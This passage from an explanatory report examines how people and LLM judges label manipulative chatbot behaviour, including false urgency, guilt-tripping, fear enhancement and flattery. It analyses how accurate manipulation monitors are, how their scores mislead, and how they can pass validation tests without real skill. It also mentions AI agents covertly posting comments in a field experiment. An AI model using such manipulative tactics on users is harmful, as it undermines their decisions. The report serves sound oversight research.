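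Agreement in the study was highest on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, with a kappa of 0.91. That label is reliable because the apology is visible in the text. However, an apology is weak evidence that the model changed its position. An LLM judge labelled all 32,340 replies, and 59% of those with an apology maintained the original claim. People can probably also apply the label "mentions a deadline" consistently, but someone still has to check whether the deadline is real.

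Decision rules involve similar compromises. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses interrupted each other so often that it was unclear whether to count a repeated remark once or three times. The researcher's team chose longer passages and counted the remark once, because they expected this to improve agreement, so their data did not show how often the jury heard it. A manipulation codebook with the same rule would not distinguish a chatbot that mentions a deadline once from one that mentions it in every message.

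Extra context is the only real remedy for missing facts, but every labeller needs the same context. Wang and colleagues replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2", yet some students recognised dialogue from films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley* and may have used what they knew of the plot to label it. If Ana uses the meal-planning app and has seen the same "final" price every week, that knowledge may make Ana's label more accurate and also increase disagreement with Tom.

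Labellers should be able to say when the facts they need are unavailable. Wang and colleagues offered "cannot decide" as an answer when asking which technique a character used, but not when asking whether the dialogue was manipulative. An undecided student had to choose yes or no, and the published labels don't show which answers were guesses.

Several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees regarded expert labellers as the gold standard but couldn't regularly afford them. In *ToxiREX*, however, expertise didn't produce high agreement. Experts labelled the English and Dutch comments, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.32 on whether a comment was toxic. Students labelled the other four languages, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.60. The comments differed between languages, so this doesn't show that students are better. Google DeepMind has compared expert and lay labels for manipulation. A dietitian could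 judge whether the chatbot's health warning is exaggerated, but it is less obvious who would be an expert on how hard a chatbot may push someone to subscribe.

### Do culture, age and gender affect the labels?

If people's backgrounds affect how much pressure they find acceptable, labels from one group may be a poor guide to how other groups would judge the same conversations. There is very little direct evidence on whether this happens with manipulation.

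Wang and colleagues compared agreement between their 14 female and three male student labellers. On average, pairs of women gave the same answer about whether a dialogue was manipulative 82% of the time, mixed pairs 83%, and pairs of men 91%. Mixed pairs agreed no less often than pairs of women, which suggests that women and men didn't apply very different standards. The figure for men comes from at most three pairs, and Wang and colleagues warn that pairs also differed in how many dialogues they shared and how hard those were. Since all the labellers were college students, the study can't show much about age.

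Research on offensive language suggests that demographic differences explain only part of why labellers disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), which reaches this conclusion, describes one study in which race helped to predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education did not, and another that found no significant gender differences across several labelling tasks.

Background may also affect how willing people are to admit uncertainty. In *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensiveness across cultures, labellers in North America and Western Europe chose "I don't understand" for about 6% of texts, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-speaking region. Women chose it more often than men (5% versus 3%), and people aged 50 or over slightly more often than younger people. Without that option, these groups would presumably have guessed at different rates.

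Two chatbot studies hint that age and culture might affect how people label manipulation. In *CompanionSim* (2026), older Americans found chatbots less likable and less trustworthy when they behaved like companions. Older Americans might therefore be quicker to label friendliness as manipulative, but nobody in the study was asked to label manipulation. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) suggests that direct advice may seem more manipulative in cultures that favour indirect communication, giving Japan and the UK as examples. The researchers raise this plausible design concern in their discussion but present no measurements of it. A proper test would give people in different countries and age groups the same conversations, codebook and background facts.

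### Is the remaining disagreement noise?

Researchers take two main views of any disagreement that remains after a team has corrected labelling slips, improved its codebook and given labellers the missing facts.

On one view, labellers disagree because some of them make mistakes on items that have a right answer, so the team should take a majority vote or remove the disputed items. Voting works well when labellers are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If three such labellers are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

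There is a good case for applying this view to manipulation. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the label depends partly on how a message is likely to affect someone's decision-making, and a labeller can be wrong about that. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue, some labellers will mistakenly answer "no" because the chatbot hid its influence well. A team that treated those answers as equally valid opinions would class the subtlest manipulation as merely debatable.

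The other view is that disagreement is information the team should keep. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" for these cases because the word implies that the different answers can't all be right. Perspectivist annotation applies this idea by keeping each person's labels and treating them as separate points of view.

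The best argument for keeping disputed labels is that some questions have no single answer. If Ana and Tom both know that the price ends tonight, and disagree only about whether the chatbot should have said so to someone who wanted to think, a third person's vote reveals that person's standards, not a fact that Ana or Tom missed. A majority label also hides whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. There is some evidence that disputed labels carry useful information, too. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that examples with low agreement still helped to train systems to detect offensive language, and concluded that people had not labelled them at random.

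Researchers disagree about how to handle labels for subjective tasks. Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried to keep only courtroom dialogues with a majority consensus because, they say, manipulation is inherently subjective. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a public competition on learning from disagreement, calls it "obviously inappropriate" to train a system on combined labels when a task is subjective. Filtering leaves clear examples but removes the cases that would show where people judge ordinary sales talk differently.

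That competition was the second in a series called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None of its datasets concerned manipulation. If three of four people called a reply ironic, systems had to predict the 75% share in one task and which person had disagreed in the other.

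The second task was much easier for some datasets than for others. For irony, which 506 people labelled, the best system's error rate in predicting individual answers was 29%, barely better than the 32% from always giving the most common answer. For the sentence task, where the same four people labelled the whole dataset and explained their choices, the best error rate was 12%, against 35% for the same simple method. The overall winner improved greatly with examples of each person's earlier labels and hardly at all with demographic details, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Every labeller in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the judgement of someone new, such as a user of a meal-planning app.

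The main difficulty for this view is that some unusual labels come from people who were tired or had misread the question, rather than from thoughtful minority opinions. Plank acknowledges that it is still hard to separate errors from meaningful variation. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that estimates how much variation comes from difficult items, labellers' individual biases and passing noise. They also offer a test of whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each labeller better fits a particular task.

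The two views imply different meanings for the word "manipulative". Treating disagreement as noise assumes that a message either is manipulative or isn't, and that each label is an attempt to detect which. If disagreement is information, the label depends partly on the labeller's own standards, and the most accurate result may be that seven in ten readers consider a message manipulative. A monitor is then harder to score because there is no single correct answer to compare its output with.

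Labellers can disagree about facts or about values, and the two kinds of disagreement need different treatment. If a message says a price ends tonight, a team should check whether that is true instead of taking a vote or preserving both opinions. Whether it is acceptable to mention a real deadline to a hesitant customer is partly a question of values, so a split among well-informed labellers is worth recording. A company still has to decide whether to flag the message when three readers in ten object, or only when most do. If the dataset contains only majority labels, its creators have already chosen the second option.

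## How well do language models label manipulative tactics?

Most tests of automated labelling treat human labels as correct and measure how often a model matches them. By this measure, language models detect blatant manipulation well but are much worse at judging borderline cases and naming the tactic. Google DeepMind's judge, for example, was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% of the time on difficult ones.

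### Training a classifier or prompting a judge

Contro and colleagues tried both of the usual methods on their simulated chatbot conversations. The first was to train a small classifier on conversations that people had already labelled. In their best classifier, a small language model called BERT first turned the text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning. It did this one sentence at a time because the conversations averaged more than 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for BERT to process at once. A second network, a BiLSTM, then processed the resulting sequence forwards and backwards and gave eight yes-or-no labels, one for manipulation in general and one for each of seven tactics.

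During training, the software compared these answers with the human labels, adjusted the network to reduce its errors, and went through the training conversations 20 times. Such a classifier learns which wording tends to accompany the label "gaslighting" without being given a definition, so it also learns any quirks in how people applied the label.

In the second method, the researchers gave an LLM judge the conversation and the definitions, and asked for a yes or no on each label. They used this prompt without worked examples ("zero-shot") and with five conversations and their human labels added ("few-shot").

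For a fair comparison, the data were split into five parts. Each small classifier was trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, and this was repeated until every part had served as the test. The LLM judges needed no training and labelled the same five parts.

Adding examples made almost no difference. The researchers tested five models with and without them, and no model's overall score changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because five example conversations are too few to show where each of the eight labels applies. Reasoning didn't obviously help either. Perplexity R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.58 with examples, the same as Claude 3.5 with examples and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 without them. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't test the same model with and without reasoning.

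Model size also mattered little. The small BERT classifier scored about 0.60, close to the 0.62 of the best LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

### F1, and what a monitor that flags everything would score

These scores are values of F1, which combines precision and recall:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

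F1 is 1 if a monitor flags every item it should and nothing else. It stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a monitor with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, not the average of 0.5. A monitor therefore can't score well by flagging only a few obvious cases.

F1 doesn't count harmless items that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. When manipulation is common, a monitor can therefore score well by flagging everything, because its recall is then 1 and its precision equals the share of items that are manipulative.

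| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro: precision | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recall | Gemini 2.5 Pro: F1 | BERT classifier: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General manipulation | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Peer pressure | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gaslighting | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Negging | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
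| Reciprocity pressure | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| All eight labels | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Gemini's F1 of 0.91 for general manipulation is less impressive given that flagging every conversation would score 0.80. Contro and colleagues list 746 annotations by type of prompt. Labellers found manipulation in 84% of the 450 whose prompt named a tactic, 75% of the 144 whose prompt asked for persuasion and 10% of the 152 whose prompt asked for helpfulness, or about 67% overall. A monitor that flagged every conversation would therefore have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, which gives this F1.

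Gemini is clearly better than that, but the BERT classifier, at 0.81, is barely better by this measure. Gemini's precision and recall imply that in 100 conversations, 67 of them manipulative, it would catch roughly 64. It would also wrongly flag roughly 10 of the other 33, or nearly three in ten of the conversations that people considered harmless.

The exact baseline is uncertain because the paper gives the share of conversations with a prompt naming a tactic as 80% in the text but 60% in the table of annotations. If the text is right, labellers found manipulation in about 76% of conversations, and flagging every conversation would score 0.86, only 0.05 below Gemini.

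Gemini's overall score of 0.62 includes general manipulation, which is by far the easiest label for it. On the seven tactics alone, Gemini and the BERT classifier both have an average F1 of 0.57. Gemini's whole advantage over the far smaller BERT model therefore comes from being better at recognising that a conversation is manipulative.

Gemini does better on peer pressure and reciprocity, while the classifier does better on the other five tactics, especially gaslighting. The classifier may have an advantage on gaslighting because it was trained on these labellers' use of the word. They found gaslighting in more than half of the conversations that aimed only to persuade, so they applied the term much more broadly than a language model might if it relied on the written definition.

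A lower F1 score can reflect more skill if the tactic is rarer, because the baseline of flagging every conversation scores higher for common tactics. If half of the conversations had the gaslighting label, flagging them all would score 0.67, above Gemini's 0.63. For reciprocity, the agreement figures suggest that about 16% of labels were "present". Flagging every conversation would then score 0.28, the same as the BERT classifier, and Gemini's 0.51 would be a real improvement.

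Contro and colleagues conclude that none of these systems is ready for real oversight. They expect a monitor reading large numbers of conversations to produce too many false positives for each true positive.

### Google DeepMind's judge on clear and difficult cases

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues described how they tested the language model judge that counts manipulative cues in their experiments. The judge had to decide whether a single chatbot response contained each of eight cues, and its prompt included worked examples. The team collected 499 responses from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from earlier studies with real participants. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels, and experts and the researchers added more.

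In the first test, between two and five professors who study manipulation, deception or persuasion labelled clear examples with and without each cue. The judge's accuracy was 0.948, its precision 0.928 and its recall 0.938. If all three figures come from the same set of labels, about 39% of the examples contained the cue, and the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

The second test used a "challenge set" of edge cases. For each cue, the team took up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. An updated judge relabelled them, and two people labelled them using written definitions and examples. The updated judge's accuracy against the human labels was only 0.573, and its precision was 0.699.

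The judge's 57% accuracy may be lower than it would have scored by flagging every response. Suppose it flagged 50 out of 100 responses. At that precision, 35 flags would be right and 15 wrong. The judge made about 43 errors in total, so it would also have missed 28 cues. The people would then have found the cue in 63 responses (35 flagged and 28 missed), so flagging all 100 would have been right 63% of the time.

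Akbulut and colleagues don't say how many responses the updated judge flagged, but its true performance was poor either way. If it flagged more than about 37% of them, it was less accurate than flagging everything. If it flagged fewer, it missed more than half of the responses in which people saw the cue. In kappa terms, its agreement with those people can't have been above about 0.18. (This again assumes that the published figures pool all eight cues.)

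Neither 95% nor 57% is an estimate of the judge's accuracy on ordinary conversations, because the first test left out the hard cases and the second left out the obviously harmless responses that make up much of everyday use. The challenge set also contains none of the manipulation that an earlier judge missed, because it includes only responses flagged by that judge.

The team validated the judge only on conversations about public policy, and counted cues with it only in those conversations. Its accuracy on other kinds of conversation, such as a sales pitch from a meal-planning app, is unknown.

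### Is the judge steadier than ordinary labellers?

In a third test, experts labelled a small number of responses from the challenge set. They agreed little with the judge (alpha of 0.15) and even less with the lay labellers (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured "a more stable, albeit conservative, representation of manipulative cues".

That conclusion overrates the judge. An alpha of 0.15 means that the experts and the judge disagreed 85% as often as they would have by chance. If about half of the labels were "present", chance disagreement would be 50%, so the experts would have disagreed with the judge on about 42% of responses and with lay people on about 52%. In a sample of 40, for example, that difference would be only four responses. Without the sample size, we can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

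Testing on borderline responses lowers alpha. If an expert and a judge label 50 borderline responses, each flags 25, and they agree on 30, alpha is about 0.2. If they also label 50 harmless responses and both correctly leave them all unflagged, they agree on 80 out of 100 and alpha rises to about 0.47, although neither has become any better at the difficult cases. The judge might therefore agree with experts reasonably well on a normal mix of conversations, but the lay labellers' alpha would rise too.

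Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a judge is stable. To test that, researchers would have to give it the same responses again, perhaps with slightly different wording in the prompt, and see whether the labels changed, though a judge that passed could still be consistently wrong.

The experts and the judge may also have shared assumptions that the lay labellers lacked. Academic experts helped choose the eight cues and labelled the clear examples used to assess the judge, while the lay labellers had only the written definitions and some examples. The lay labellers might have agreed with the experts more often after the kind of discussion that helped other labelling teams. The test therefore gives some reason to doubt the lay labels on hard cases, but it is very weak evidence that the judge labels those cases reliably.

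### Other tests from 2026

Some other studies report much better results. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to label comments that AI agents had posted covertly during a field experiment that was later discontinued. On the hardest set of labels, which covered attempts to exploit cognitive biases, the model's kappa was 0.895 with one human rater and 0.920 with the other. The two raters agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.835.

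A model can agree with each of two people more than they agree with each other if they make a few different mistakes and the model avoids them all. But the researchers had also used the test comments to revise their label definitions, so they describe the accuracy as an upper bound for new material.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges. Its benchmark checks whether chatbots encourage unhealthy intimacy, dependence or overuse. It covers some tactics a manipulation monitor might look for, such as flattery and "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted. It also covers habits that needn't be manipulative, such as a chatbot saying "we" as though it were human.

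In their first check, six people labelled replies from chatbots, with two people for each of 90 replies. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.71 with them, compared with 0.76 between the people. A second check used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules:

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Kappa | Contradicted both people, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 86.7% | 0.73 | – |
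| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 0.65 | 20 of 156 replies (13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4% | 0.59 | 25 of 156 replies (16%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 0.44 | 39 of 156 replies (25%) |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. When two people label a reply differently, any judge must contradict one of them, so those mismatches don't measure the judge's reliability. The remaining mismatches come in pairs, because each pair is a reply where the judge contradicted two people who agreed. Claude did this for about one reply in eight and GPT-5.4 for one in four.

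The four newest models in Huang and colleagues' study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, came out in September 2026. The study tested these models only as chatbots, so it doesn't show how accurately the latest models would label manipulative tactics.

Petrova and colleagues gave three open models a much finer set of labels. The models assigned each message from the people asking for donations one of 41 strategies or one of nine labels for ordinary conversation. For each message, they saw up to five earlier turns, chose a broad category and then picked a strategy within it.

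No human labels existed for the full list of tactics, so the researchers merged the model's labels and the older human labels into the same three groups (persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else) and compared them. Agreement (kappa) was 0.507 over 3,047 messages. Guilt and sympathy both count as appeals, so this figure doesn't show whether the model could distinguish them.

An expert also reviewed 100 of the main model's labels and confirmed 84. Most of the 16 rejected labels were close to correct, such as an appeal to emotion in place of an appeal to empathy. But the expert saw each label before judging it, which probably raised the number confirmed, because it is easier to accept "emotional appeal" as reasonable than to choose it from 50 options.

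Disagreement between the models is another reason for doubt. All three chose the same label for only 34% of messages. If each message has one right label, at least one model was wrong on the other 66%, so the three made at least 66 errors per 100 messages. If the main model was 84% accurate, it made 16 of these errors and the other two made at least 50, or 25 each on average. The 84% figure might not hold for the whole dataset, because the expert's sample covered every label the model had used, including rare ones. Still, it is unlikely that all three models were about 84% accurate.

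Yue and colleagues compared scores instead of labels. Their judge, GPT-4o, rated fifteen strategies in each conversation, and they compared its total with the human total for 1,680 conversations. The standardised scores had a correlation of 0.459. They call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable, citing a very small p-value.

With that many conversations, though, a small p-value shows only that the correlation isn't zero. A correlation of 0.459 means the judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in people's scores. The correlation also compares only total scores, so it can miss disagreement about which tactics were used. If Ana gives a conversation 8 points for false urgency and the judge gives it 8 for emotional blackmail, their totals match.

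The judge's totals also fell mostly between 20 and 40, a much narrower range than people's, so a monitor that flagged judge totals above 50 would rarely flag anything.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What the labeller had to decide | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, first test | Does this response contain this cue? | Clear examples | Accuracy 0.948 |
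| *How Far Did They Go?* | Which cognitive-bias tactics does this comment use? | Comments also used to revise the definitions | Kappa 0.895 and 0.920 |
| Huang and colleagues | Does this reply break this rule? | Replies to messages chosen to provoke violations | Kappa 0.71, then 0.65, for the main judge |
| Petrova and colleagues | Which of 50 labels fits this message? | Donation requests, scored on three merged groups | Kappa 0.507 |
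| Yue and colleagues | How strong is each of fifteen strategies? | Conversations chosen to cover a range of intensities | Correlation 0.459 |
| Contro and colleagues | Which of eight labels fit this conversation? | Simulated conversations | F1 0.62 for the best judge |
| Akbulut and colleagues, second test | Does this response contain this cue? | Responses flagged by an earlier judge | Accuracy 0.573 |

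The results use different measures, so their order in the table isn't a ranking. For instance, a kappa of 0.507 represents much better agreement than an accuracy of 0.573.

The two tests at Google DeepMind show most clearly how the material affects accuracy, because both used the same cues and the same type of judge. Accuracy fell by more than a third from clear examples to borderline ones. Some of that drop may come from the reference labels, which professors supplied in the first test and lay people in the second.

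Reliability also depends on how the question is posed. Huang and colleagues gave their judge one reply and told it which rule to check. A judge that reads a whole conversation and chooses from a long list of labels can go wrong in many more ways. It may detect the manipulation but choose a similar but incorrect label, or apply the right label to the wrong sentence.

Results also depend on how much of the evidence is in the text. In the second *EUDAIMONIA* test, Claude's kappa was 0.95 for fabricated personal information, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body or a hobby, which a judge can check from the sentence alone. Its kappa was 0.42 for deference (going along with a user's claims even when they are wrong or questionable). To label deference, the judge has to work out whether the user was wrong. People also found deference harder, with a kappa of 0.57, but they had much less trouble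 than the judges with some other rules.

Finally, some tests aren't independent of the model being tested. If researchers revise their definitions until a model labels a set of comments correctly, it will score highly on those comments. An expert who sees the model's answers first will accept some that an independent labeller would not have chosen. The most trustworthy scores come from comparing the model's labels with those of people who labelled new material without seeing its answers, and these scores tend to be lower.

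### Typical mistakes

Judges seem to confuse an alarming subject with a scare tactic. In *ChatbotManip*, Gemini found 91% of the conversations that people had labelled as fear enhancement, but it flagged about 1.9 times as many conversations as people did, and more than half of its flags were wrong. The definition requires the chatbot to dwell on a feared result of refusing its request and to intensify that fear. A judge that reacts to the topic would flag many more conversations. For example, one of the dataset's scenarios is a referendum on nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, where even an honest answer has to mention danger. This explanation is a guess, because Contro and colleagues don't examine individual mistakes, but it fits the high recall and low precision.

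Flattery is similarly hard to label. In the second *EUDAIMONIA* test, two people agreed about flattery in 18 of 20 replies. Claude disagreed with them on five of those 18, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each disagreed on six. The models had to decide whether praise went beyond what the user's message deserved, which Huang and colleagues call the hardest judgement in their rules to automate. The published figures don't show whether the models flagged ordinary warmth or missed real flattery. All three models also labelled the same 20 replies, so their results amount to one very small test.

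The classifiers missed most of the reciprocity that people had labelled, the opposite of their problem with fear. Gemini found only 44% of the cases, and the BERT classifier found 21%. Chatbots constantly do favours, so a judge has to notice when a chatbot uses one to support a request. It might well catch the meal-planning chatbot's line about the free plan, which links the favour and the request in one sentence. If the chatbot had written the plan, chatted about recipes for ten turns and then asked for the subscription "in return", the link would be easier to miss. The human labels are also uncertain, because people often disagreed about reciprocity.

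Language models may miss some tactics entirely. Yue and colleagues' judge found no cases of two strategies, doubling down and fact denial, in 13,000 conversations. This could be because safety training has taught models to avoid such blatant tactics, as the researchers suggest, or because the judge can't recognise them. A simple check would be to test whether the judge detects these tactics in conversations written to contain them.

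### When models agree with each other

Researchers often run several models and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. This works only if the models make different mistakes, because models that misread the same sentences can agree on the wrong labels.

Models seem to make some of the same mistakes. Petrova and colleagues' three models agreed with each other quite well on whether a message in the donation dialogues was persuasion or ordinary conversation, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.75. The main model matched the human labels best, but its kappa with them was only 0.507. That comparison sorted messages into three groups instead of two, so it was slightly harder. Even so, the models seem to have applied a similar standard for persuasion, which differed from the human labellers'.

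Agreement in rankings can be even more misleading, because judges can rank chatbots alike while labelling individual replies differently. Huang and colleagues ranked 26 chatbots by how often they broke the rules, and the ranking hardly changed when a different company's model was the judge (the rank correlation was at least 0.96). This supports using the rankings to compare chatbots, and it suggests that no judge strongly favoured its own company's models. But GPT-5.4 produced nearly the same ranking as Claude even though it disagreed with human judgments about twice as often. Errors on individual replies can average out over thousands of them, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a particular user's conversation was labelled correctly.

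Requiring every model to agree before flagging a dialogue could miss many real cases. In the donation study, the main model found guilt appeals in 104 dialogues, and the other two found them in 35 and 36. At least one model flagged about 114 dialogues, but all three agreed on only 16. Requiring agreement would therefore drop the other 98 or so (about 86%), though nobody has checked how many of those really contained a guilt appeal.

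## How can a classifier be tested when its human labels are in dispute?

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 chatbot turns, 100 of which are manipulative, and flags exactly those 100. Researchers test it against the labels of one person, who catches 80 of the manipulative turns and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900, for a total of 278 flags. Only 80 turns are on both lists, so the monitor's measured precision is 80% (80 of 100) and its measured recall is 29% (80 of 278).

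When a flawless monitor is scored against a labeller's labels, its measured precision equals the labeller's true recall (80 of 100), and its measured recall equals the labeller's true precision (80 of 278). Both scores reflect the labeller's errors, but a reader who saw only the published scores would probably conclude that the monitor misses most manipulation.

### How label errors distort a score

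The opposite can also happen. Suppose 150 of the 198 wrong flags are truthful deadlines, because the codebook defines false urgency too broadly. A second monitor has learned the same broad rule, so it flags those 150 turns along with the 80 that the labeller caught. It scores far better than the flawless monitor:

| Compared with the same labeller | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
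|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless monitor | 80% | 29% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Monitor that shares 150 of the labeller's wrong flags | 100% | 83% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Another person with the same error rates but independent mistakes | 24% | 24% | 0.24 | 0.42 |

A team that chose between the two monitors by measured F1 would pick the wrong one. Classifiers trained on human labels are especially prone to this problem, because the same people often label both the training and test data.

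How much a labeller's wrong flags lower measured recall depends on how rare manipulation is. If 5,000 of the 10,000 turns were manipulative, the same labeller would catch 4,000 and wrongly flag 100. The flawless monitor's measured precision would still be 80%, but its measured recall would be 98%. The same labelling habits would therefore lower measured recall much more in a test on ordinary conversations than on datasets with a lot of staged manipulation, such as *ChatbotManip*.

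### Majority votes

The usual remedy is to have several people label each turn and treat the majority answer as correct. If three people had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, the majority would catch about 90 of the 100 manipulative turns and wrongly flag about 12 harmless ones. The flawless monitor's measured F1 would then rise from 0.42 to 0.89.

Taking a majority vote among labelers doesn't remove mistakes they share, such as following a rule that any deadline is false urgency. Because the majority label doesn't show how the labelers split, a classifier loses as many points for matching a reasonable minority's label as for making an absurd mistake.

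### Comparing the monitor with each person

Another approach is to compare the monitor's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In the 10,000-turn example, two people who make mistakes independently would have a kappa of 0.22, while the flawless monitor's kappa with either of them would be 0.41. Both numbers look poor alone, but the difference between them suggests that the monitor is better than a typical labeller. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for *EUDAIMONIA*.

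Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three labellers, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. With Ana, Tom and a third labeller, Sam, it would work like this:

1. Leave out Ana. For each turn, find what share of the remaining labellers, Tom and Sam, agree with the monitor, and what share agree with Ana.
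2. Credit the turn to whichever of the two has the higher share. Credit a tie to both.
3. Add up the credits. Suppose that over 100 turns the monitor does better on 12, Ana does better on 8, and they tie on 80. The monitor is at least as good on 92% of turns, and Ana on 88%.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because a monitor is cheaper than a person. Then use a t-test to check whether the monitor's figure is higher by more than chance would explain.
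5. Repeat this with Tom left out, then Sam, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the monitor if it wins against at least half of the labellers.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 percentage points when the labellers are crowd workers, 15 for trained labellers and 20 for experts. In the example, the monitor passes against Ana with an allowance of 10 points (p is about 0.001) but not without one (p is about 0.19). A pass can therefore mean only that the monitor isn't much worse than a person.

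The allowance has a large effect on the result. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four language models and found that almost every model failed when the allowance was below 5 points, and almost every model passed when it was above 30. With the recommended values, at least one of the six models in the full study passed on nine of the ten datasets.

Rare labels cause a more serious problem, because a useless monitor that flags nothing can pass. Suppose Ana, Tom and Sam each have the error rates in the 10,000-turn example. Ana flags about 278 turns. On about 193 of them, neither Tom nor Sam agrees with her, so the monitor gets credit for matching them. Tom and Sam both agree with Ana on only about 51. All the other turns are ties, so the monitor scores higher than Ana even without an allowance.

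Calderon and colleagues recognise this flaw and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. This helps but may not be enough for a monitor. By the same calculation, reweighting would put Ana ahead by about 8 percentage points, which is within the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, so a monitor that never flagged anything would still pass with a large enough sample.

### Swapping one label for the monitor's

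The alternative annotator test also needs the same people to label many of the same items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method draws three human labels for each item and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label, recalculates alpha, and repeats this on hundreds of random samples of the items. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

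Because alpha corrects for chance, a model is less likely to pass this version by always giving the same answer. In simulations, a model that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was close to zero, and then in at most 32% of runs.

Omar and colleagues could check the test against known answers in one dataset, which contained photographs sorted into ten categories. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works when people's mistakes are mostly independent of each other, but a badly written definition is much less likely to affect labels for photographs than labels for manipulation.

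Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The dataset closest to manipulation contained people's ratings of how persuasive arguments were. These ratings had an alpha of 0.31, and substituting a model's rating lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18 with the standard prompt. None of the 11 models passed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Rating persuasiveness isn't the same as naming a tactic, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strong general model can replace a human labeller.

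Yes-or-no labels also need larger samples. In simulations with 200 items and two possible labels, the test passed 82% of the models that were truly better than the people. With four or more labels, it passed at least 98%.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A monitor does well on all of these tests by matching what labellers have in common. If informed people disagree about whether a chatbot should mention a real deadline to a hesitant customer, it may be better to test whether the monitor can predict how they split. Suppose three in ten labellers object to the message. A monitor that estimates a 30% chance of objection describes their views accurately, unlike one that is certain nobody would object. If both returned "not manipulative", scoring them against the majority vote would mark both as correct.

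The difference matters once a company chooses a threshold. If it wants to review any message that at least a quarter of readers would find manipulative, only the first monitor flags this one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking how often the judge's decision to allow or suppress an item matches the decision that the whole spread of human ratings would imply. When five commercial models rated toxic comments, the usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that took several acceptable answers into account.

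Their explanation is that people and models may resolve doubt differently. A labeller who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable still has to choose one if the form allows only one answer. Ana might choose "no" whenever a message is borderline, and a judge might choose "yes". They would then disagree on every borderline message despite holding the same view of it. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting people select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

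A test of this kind needs many labels for each item. With three labellers, the share who object to a message can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even with ten, sampling error is large. If 30% of all readers would object, a group of ten could easily contain one objector or five.

A model can also match the overall spread of labels but match a particular group's labels poorly. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed their test on the pooled labels. When the models were tested on 13 demographic groups separately, only one passed for every group, and the other three all failed for Latinx labellers. The failures were narrow, and with so many tests some could be due to chance, but a company whose users differ from its labellers would want to know about them.

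### Estimating each labeller's error rates

When some of the spread in labels comes from carelessness, a monitor scored on matching that spread gets credit for predicting people's mistakes. Statisticians can estimate those mistakes without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for this in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example.

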